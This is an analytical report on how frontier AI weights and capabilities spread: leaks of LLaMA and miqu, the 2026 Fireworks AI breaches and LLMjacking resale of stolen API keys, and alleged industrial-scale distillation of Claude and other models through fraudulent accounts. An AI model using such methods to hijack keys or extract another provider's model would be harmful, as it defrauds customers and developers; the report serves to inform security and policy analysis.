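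Meta lost the power to choose who used LLaMA. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of fraud, malware and harassment before distributing the model.

### Mistral's "miqu", 2024

In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral had trained that model starting from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

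The largest of the leaked files was under 50 gigabytes, small enough to run on two high-end gaming graphics cards. Hobbyists rated the model among the best they could download, fine-tuned it and merged it with other descendants of Llama 2. The leak came with no licence, so a company couldn't legally build a product on the model.

Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner find out which customer leaked a file. Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mensch only suggested, on the model's page, that the uploader credit the company.

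The leak did Mistral no visible harm. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, in February, and in June it raised €600 million at a valuation of about €5.8 billion. Meta published the stronger Llama 3 in April, so people using the leaked model had an edge over users of openly released models for less than three months. This fits the idea that a developer's value lies mostly in its capacity to train successors, though the leaked model was already old when it leaked.

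### Fireworks AI, 2026

Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them train their own versions, did suffer a break-in. Its account of what had been accessed grew over a month. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company discovered somebody misusing its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. The company's first bulletin said the intruder had reached keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with Fireworks. The company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or queries, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting that position on 7 November.

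Two days later Fireworks published an update based on an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks. It now said that the October breach had affected customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the last item as incomplete model weights. 杨 (2026) does too, in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, and also reports that the investigation may find more. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

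"Incomplete" weights could be a copy saved during training, which is a working model but weaker than the finished version, or a fragment of a weights file, which is usually useless. 杨 writes of unfinished weights, which suggests the first meaning. An admission that a breach affected the models doesn't prove that the intruder copied them.

Even working copies would probably have been of little use to a thief. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so many of its customers' unfinished models were presumably adaptations of models anyone can download. The thief would then have gained only the adaptations, which could matter a great deal to the customers who paid for them but wouldn't help anyone catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

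A second break-in followed on 24 October. The intruder got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then ran an unauthorised program on those machines. Tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal.

### Why the thieves wanted keys

Fireworks blames the early-October breach on a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a business that security researchers call LLMjacking. The thief steals the key that identifies a customer to a model provider, then resells access while the provider bills the customer. Fireworks was one of many targets. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine companies that had disclosed break-ins that month, and their employer, the security company Wiz, later raised the count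 to 14. Fireworks and two others reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had attacked them.

Read and McCarthy tracked two keys stolen through one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a single request for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one for Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. Four days later, one key began receiving a burst of about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, and roughly 90% of them succeeded. Opus models handled three-quarters of the successful requests. Infobae reports that the other key received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and that the two keys together ran up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. Google's incident responders have seen losses reach $1 million at some organisations, according to Greig.

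A stolen key is often more useful to a criminal than a weights file, because it gives access to a stronger model already running on someone else's chips at someone else's expense. But the owner can cancel a key, and the 30-hour flood ended when the victim dealt with the compromised one.

The thefts hurt customers and small hosting companies more than they hurt frontier developers. Uber says an intruder used its vendor's credentials to read drivers' licence data. Cursor, the programming tool maker, says a key it had given to Fireworks gave access to stored records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered extension, which was available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. Notion, the office software maker, says the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three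 incidents. Zeabur, another breached host, is closing because of its own incident.

A rival developer might find the coding records more useful than the unfinished weights, because it could train a model on the records. Two of the breached companies, OpenCode and CommandCode, attributed their break-ins to distillation attempts. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had sold or published the material taken from Fireworks.

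### Stolen know-how

In the most thoroughly documented theft from a leading AI company, the thief took technical files rather than weights. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded to a personal account more than a thousand confidential files describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training run. Copying the text into a notes program on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile he was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another.

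Google discovered the uploads in late 2023, after it learned that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a sentence of up to 15 years.

These files were of much less immediate use to Ding than LLaMA was to someone with a laptop. Designs for a computing cluster are useful only to an organisation that can make or buy the chips, and there is no public sign that his start-up built anything comparable to Google's systems. The theft might have mattered more if a large Chinese company had received the documents.

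In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology and stole details of its design. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024.

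### Why the public record is so short

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. Around the start of October 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked five AI companies for data on attempts to steal their weights. Reuters wrote at the time that few cases were known.

These statements are consistent with the LLaMA and miqu leaks if theft means breaking in. Meta and Mistral had shared the weights willingly, and a recipient broke the terms. A leaked file works as well as a stolen one, so this distinction makes little difference to the spread of power. It matters more to a developer choosing its defences, because security against break-ins can't stop a leak by someone who is allowed to have the file. The Fireworks breaches came after both statements and are known to have affected only incomplete models belonging to customers.

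An older case, the October 2022 breach of NovelAI, is harder to exclude. Intruders broke into the code repositories of this small company, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime. The files that then circulated online included the weights of its image generator, which hobbyists used as the basis for many other models. A count limited to confirmed thefts of general-purpose models could still reasonably leave this case out, because NovelAI announced the theft of software and source code, and its model was specialised.

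All of these cases became public for reasons that wouldn't apply to a theft by a government. People learned of the LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI files because somebody posted them. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the intruder had accessed drivers' licences, which American breach laws protect as personal information. Those laws wouldn't require a developer to report the theft of its weights alone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does cover the theft of weights, but it requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

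A state that wanted the weights for its own use would have no reason to post or sell them. It could run the model on a closed network, so outsiders couldn't compare its answers with the original's the way users did with miqu. If its officials or companies suddenly did better work, it could credit its own researchers. Secrecy would also protect its spies' access, so they could steal each new model.

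The victim might not know either. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for more than a year, even though they came from an employee's laptop. Investigators are also short of time. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that most of the 16 companies Reuters surveyed saw breaches rise sharply in October. One of them, Sygnia, turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year. With fewer investigations, more intruders will leave before anyone establishes what they took.

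A calculation shows how little the silence proves. Let p be the probability, before looking at the public record, that a state has stolen a frontier model, and let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 30%. If nine thefts in ten come to light, the absence of any report cuts p to about 4%. If only one in ten does, p is still about 28%. The 30% is an arbitrary starting point, but if RAND's experts are right about how rarely top state operations come to light, the second case is more realistic.

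Khanna's request could produce better evidence, because companies see failed attempts that never reach the news. Their figures would still leave out any attempts they didn't detect, which are the ones most likely to have succeeded.

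## Can a model be copied without touching its weights?

A customer who never sees a developer's weights can still send the model questions and train another model on the answers. This process, called distillation, produces new weights rather than a copy of the originals. The new model often has a different size and design, but it behaves like the original on the kinds of questions the customer asked. In 2026 American officials accused six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. If they are right about how much distillation contributes, keeping weights secret protects a lead much less than it seems to.

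### How distillation works

Researchers call the model being copied the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The imitator first chooses prompts. Each prompt yields one sample of the teacher's behaviour, so a developer that wants a model that programs better sends programming tasks instead of a random mix. The imitator then collects the teacher's answers and usually throws out the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. Finally, the student predicts each answer token by token from its prompt, and training adjusts the student's weights to give more probability to what the teacher wrote.

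Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described this method, which they called distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network (the teacher) to one small enough to serve many users (the student). They owned the teacher, so they could see every probability it assigned. A network that recognises a photo of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a much larger one than it gives to "carrot". The student can learn from these small probabilities which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

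Let pᵢ be the probability that the teacher gives to token i, and qᵢ the probability that the student gives to it. The loss, which measures how far off the student is, is

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives them 60%, 35% and 5% has a loss of 0.60, and the lowest possible loss is 0.38. Hinton and his co-authors also flattened the teacher's probabilities so that the small ones counted for more. They did this by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 90%, 8% and 2% into 69%, 21% and 10%.

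Paying customers of a closed model usually get text without the full probabilities. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln q(yₜ)

where q(yₜ) is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's t-th token, having read the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the ordinary loss of language-model training, with the teacher as the author of the text. Over enough samples it pushes the student towards the same probabilities as the first formula, but each sample carries much less information. An imitator would have to ask about Australia's capital roughly 740 times to pin down Sydney's 8% to within about one percentage point. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could read it off at once, so a thief can also distil more efficiently than a customer.

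Hinton's team showed that a small network can learn more from a large network's full probabilities than from labels alone. Their large network made 67 errors on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when trained on the large network's probabilities. The team then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

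### Why worked reasoning is worth more than answers

Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a teacher model's final answer to one problem gives the student model about ten bits of information. A worked solution may run to thousands of tokens, and each step is one the student model can nearly make already, given the step before.

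Without worked solutions, a student has to find the steps by trial and error. On a problem with 20 steps, a student that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 87 attempts, and one that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million. One worked solution from the teacher can replace all those attempts, so the teacher's reasoning helps most on the problems that are hardest for the student.

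In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Trial and error alone, with rewards for correct answers, brought the model to 47% on the 2024 AIME. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions by DeepSeek's much larger R1 brought it to about 73%. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and roughly doubled its score on the same exam.

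Partly for this reason, developers of closed models often show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

### The campaigns that American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

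MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on programming and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis and operating a computer, and Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek made only about 150,000, but it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a checklist. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

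Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check these claims. Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for tighter controls on their chips, which gives it a motive to stress the problem, but it is also one of the few parties that could see the traffic.

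The largest campaign came later. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter of 10 June that operators tied to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) adds that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026), Anthropic said in the letter that the operators targeted Claude's most valuable abilities, including software engineering and long tasks. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

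The US government had made its own accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

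The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A on 8 September (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). In its text, published as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. By mid-2026, Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

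The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation of industrial-scale distillation baseless. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), defends distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accuses Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Four of the six companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

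The ministry has a point about distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Reuters also found evidence from China that doesn't depend on American officials. For The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers and companies openly describing how they train smaller models on the output of American ones. The documents are strong evidence that distillation of American models is common in China, though they can't confirm Anthropic's counts.

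### How much text is that?

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how long the exchanges were. A short answer is perhaps 1,000 tokens, and a long piece of reasoning or programming perhaps 10,000. "Billions" of tokens over "millions" of requests suggests an average nearer 1,000. For comparison, DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2.

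| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Share of a 14.8-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 billion | 0.2% to 1.9% |

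These figures leave out other companies' models and anything Anthropic didn't detect. But even ten times as much text would be a modest addition to a large model's pretraining data.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models with about 800,000 of R1's worked answers, and Alibaba allegedly collected 36 times that number. Stanford's Alpaca team used 52,000 examples. Because gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, a tiny share of a model's data could account for a large share of its skill. Token counts also understate the effect of some uses. When DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, a grade of a few tokens could determine whether the student model should repeat or avoid a solution thousands of tokens long.

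At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, all of Alibaba's answers would cost between $0.7 million and $7.2 million, compared with the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But the 1.5 billion tokens in the table's upper estimate for DeepSeek would cost under $40,000. DeepSeek's report on V3 states that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, without the earlier research and experiments. If the figure is misleading, the omitted research matters far more than the price of the answers, unless DeepSeek's costs should include part of the cost of developing the teacher models.

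### Core or supplement?

The agencies claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic makes a weaker claim than the agencies, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models.

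Some details of the advisory don't fit together. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, when the alleged distillation had ended. DeepSeek later updated both of its models under the same names, so the claim may be true of the updates, but it can't explain the original R1. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight. The state-run Global Times responded in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies offered no evidence at all. The agencies did give names, dates and models, but not the logs that would let anyone check them.

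The dispute is sharpest over Kimi K3. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of developing it through large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Users had shared a screenshot in which K3 identified itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included a good deal of Claude's text, but some of it could have come from the public web, where people often post Claude's answers. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that officials had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

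Timing also limits what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. If customers got Fable 5 around when the system card came out, Moonshot had about five weeks to use it. That may be enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to pretrain one with 2.8 trillion weights.

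Distillation also can't supply K3's design, because Claude's answers don't explain how to arrange K3's 896 experts or build its fixed-size summary of a conversation. The White House's own allegations also suggest that distillation wasn't enough. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia GB300 servers and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training, and a company wouldn't need that hardware if it could get a frontier model from Claude's answers alone.

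Research on imitation helps explain how a small amount of data can matter a great deal to one model and very little to another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the results competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but closed little or none of the gap on tasks their training examples hardly covered.

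The newer results, which look like the opposite, came from stronger student models and examples that contained worked reasoning. The Qwen models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the examples trained them to apply it step by step. Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that improving the base model helps more than training a weak one on more imitation data. Their largest dataset was also no bigger than the lowest estimate for DeepSeek in the table, so their result doesn't settle what a campaign the size of Alibaba's can do.

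On this evidence, "core" is too strong. Distillation probably saves these companies months of work on reasoning and programming, and more for a company with few researchers. It does little for the pretrained base, which takes chips, data and the know-how to train at scale. The Straits Times likewise concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A direct test would be to post-train the same base model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. The accused companies could run this test, but none has published the results for its main model.

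### Can an imitator pass its teacher?

"The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Broadband Breakfast. The math of distillation is partly consistent with this, since the loss is lowest when the student model's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that only imitates, and does so perfectly, copies the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

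Imitators can copy selectively. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. An imitator who asks eight times, and can check the answers, has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, chance of getting at least one correct solution. A student trained only on the correct solutions learns from better examples than the teacher's average, and may then solve more than 30% of such problems in a single attempt. An imitator can also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese companies of seeking the best features of each American model.

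A student model can also start from a better base than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels, often wrong, from a model at about GPT-2's level. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to GPT-3.5's level, far above its teacher, because it mostly learned from the labels which of its existing abilities to use.

Once a student can solve some hard problems, its developer can stop training it to imitate the teacher and instead reward it for correct answers. In the example of the 20-step problem, the worked solutions might raise the student's accuracy on each step from 50% to 80%. Trial and error would then succeed once in 87 attempts instead of once in a million, and the student could keep improving without the teacher. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo this way, first to predict the moves of strong human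 players and then by having it play against versions of itself. After self-play, the network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of games.

This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, code and games. If a student model learned to give legal advice or plan a business from Claude, no program can check its answers that way, so its developer needs more teaching or good human judges in those areas.

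A company that only imitates also has to accept a delay. It must wait for the teacher model's release, collect answers, train on them and test the result. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days. If training and testing took another two months, which is a guess, the student would come out about three and a half months behind its teacher. That is close to the four-month lag that Epoch AI measures for open-weight models, though other explanations fit that lag equally well. The imitator can learn only from models it can query, so it can't copy abilities that a developer keeps for internal use.

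Within those limits, distillation puts the imitator in much the same position as a thief who steals every new model. Each copy is partial and arrives late. But the imitator also has to build its own base model, run experiments and keep a research staff, which it would also need to surpass the teacher.

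## What happened to the leaders once near-copies were free?

Since 2023, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download, without stealing or distilling anything, models that perform about as well as the best closed ones did some months earlier. These releases are the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when capable weights stop being exclusive. If leaders made money mainly because only they had good weights, near-copies should have hurt them, but Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in the ten months to October 2026.

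### How many months behind?

A lag in months compares release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, computes it as

gap = D − T

where D is the date an open-weight model came out and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score between 151 and 152 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

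Since January 2026, Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months, or 7 points. It has therefore stayed roughly the same, and may have grown slightly.

The formula measures how long ago closed developers were at the level open developers have reached now, not how long open developers will take to match today's best models. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

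How far open models lag also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

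Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a new kind halves with each generation. For reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. For models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Epoch AI's steady average is compatible with this, because OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the early years, so a better closed model is usually on sale by the time an open model has matched an earlier one.

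### Kimi K3

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but it scored about five points lower on Epoch AI's index than a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. Moonshot widened the gap with Kimi K3, which it presented on 16 July 2026 and released for download on 27 July.

Moonshot AI said that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though its published results are mixed. K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a programming test, between Fable 5's 86.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 in May, so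 by that measure K3 was only about two months behind. American officials attribute this small lag partly to distillation.

K3's weights are free to download, but Willison points out that the licence requires a company selling access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. The licence for the original K2 required only that large users display the model's name. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers offered the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. A developer that can refuse a licence to large hosts can limit the price competition that identical weights would otherwise bring.

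### The leaders' revenue

Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Kahn (2026) reported in August that it was at least $65 billion by the end of July 2026. On 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

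Actual sales support these projections. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $67 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* adds that the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing and had an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Near-copies have evidently not pushed its prices down to the cost of its chips. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while other reports put it much higher.

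Moonshot released K3's weights at the end of July, which allows a crude comparison of Anthropic's growth before and after. Its run rate grew about 33% a month in the first seven months of 2026 and about 8% a month in the next three. K3 may explain some of that slowdown. But growth of 33% a month would have taken the run rate to about $150 billion by the end of October, and Anthropic was already short of chips to serve its existing customers. Growth was also uneven. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a sharp surge within a single month.

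Anthropic might have earned more without open-weight competitors, but nobody knows. The company has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so even a moderate fall in prices could seriously hurt it later.

### What are buyers paying for?

OpenRouter lets customers switch models without changing suppliers, so its traffic is good evidence of whether they still chose the leaders. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied that traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models took close to 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan, although they cost six times as much on average. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens at Vercel, a company that hosts web software, but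 accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so its average token cost about 14 times as much as an average open-weight one.

One explanation is that buyers pay for the last few months of capability. A small difference in skill can be worth a large difference in price if failures are expensive. Suppose a closed model costs P₁ per task and succeeds with probability p₁, an open one costs P₂ and succeeds with probability p₂, and each failure costs H to put right. The closed model is the better buy when

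(p₁ − p₂) × H > P₁ − P₂

In AISI's cyber tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a difference of $9.05. If a failure costs an hour of an engineer's time, say $75, Opus is worth the extra money once it succeeds about 12 percentage points more often. If a failure costs $1,000, one percentage point is enough. If a failure costs less than $9.05, as it would for sorting emails, GLM-5.2 is always cheaper overall.

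This fits the pattern in *State of AI*, where closed models take the high-value work and open models take the high-volume work. Token volume can therefore shift a lot without much revenue shifting with it. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed.

Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models dominate, but "not necessarily because they're better". If he is right, many buyers pay for closed models out of habit or caution, and could switch to open ones as they learn more. His data cover about 1% of the market and end before K3.

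Another possibility is that buyers pay for reliability and hosting. K3 was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared, at 33 tokens a second against 73 for Fable 5, and Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions because it lacked capacity. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, notes that OpenAI and its main rivals also offer legally binding commitments on uptime and confidentiality. But other companies can host models well too. The open-weight host Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers handled at the end of March.

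Distribution is harder to separate from quality. Cloutier and colleagues gave K3 a higher composite score than Fable 5, yet their staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, but also think public tests are a poor guide to real work because developers can train for them. Distribution can't explain much of the OpenRouter result, since customers there use all the models through one interface.

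Share prices may show which companies investors thought K3 would hurt. Taboga compares price changes around K3's launch with those around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5% both times. Nvidia lost 17% in 2025, because R1's low reported costs suggested that the world would need fewer chips. In 2026 Nvidia lost 4.6%, while Z.ai, listed as Zhipu AI, lost 35.1% and MiniMax lost 17.1%. Alibaba, which also develops models but has a cloud business and many other products, lost 0.7%. Futures tied to the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga concludes that open weights mostly hurt companies that sell a model and little else. He doesn't claim that K3 caused the falls, because they coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

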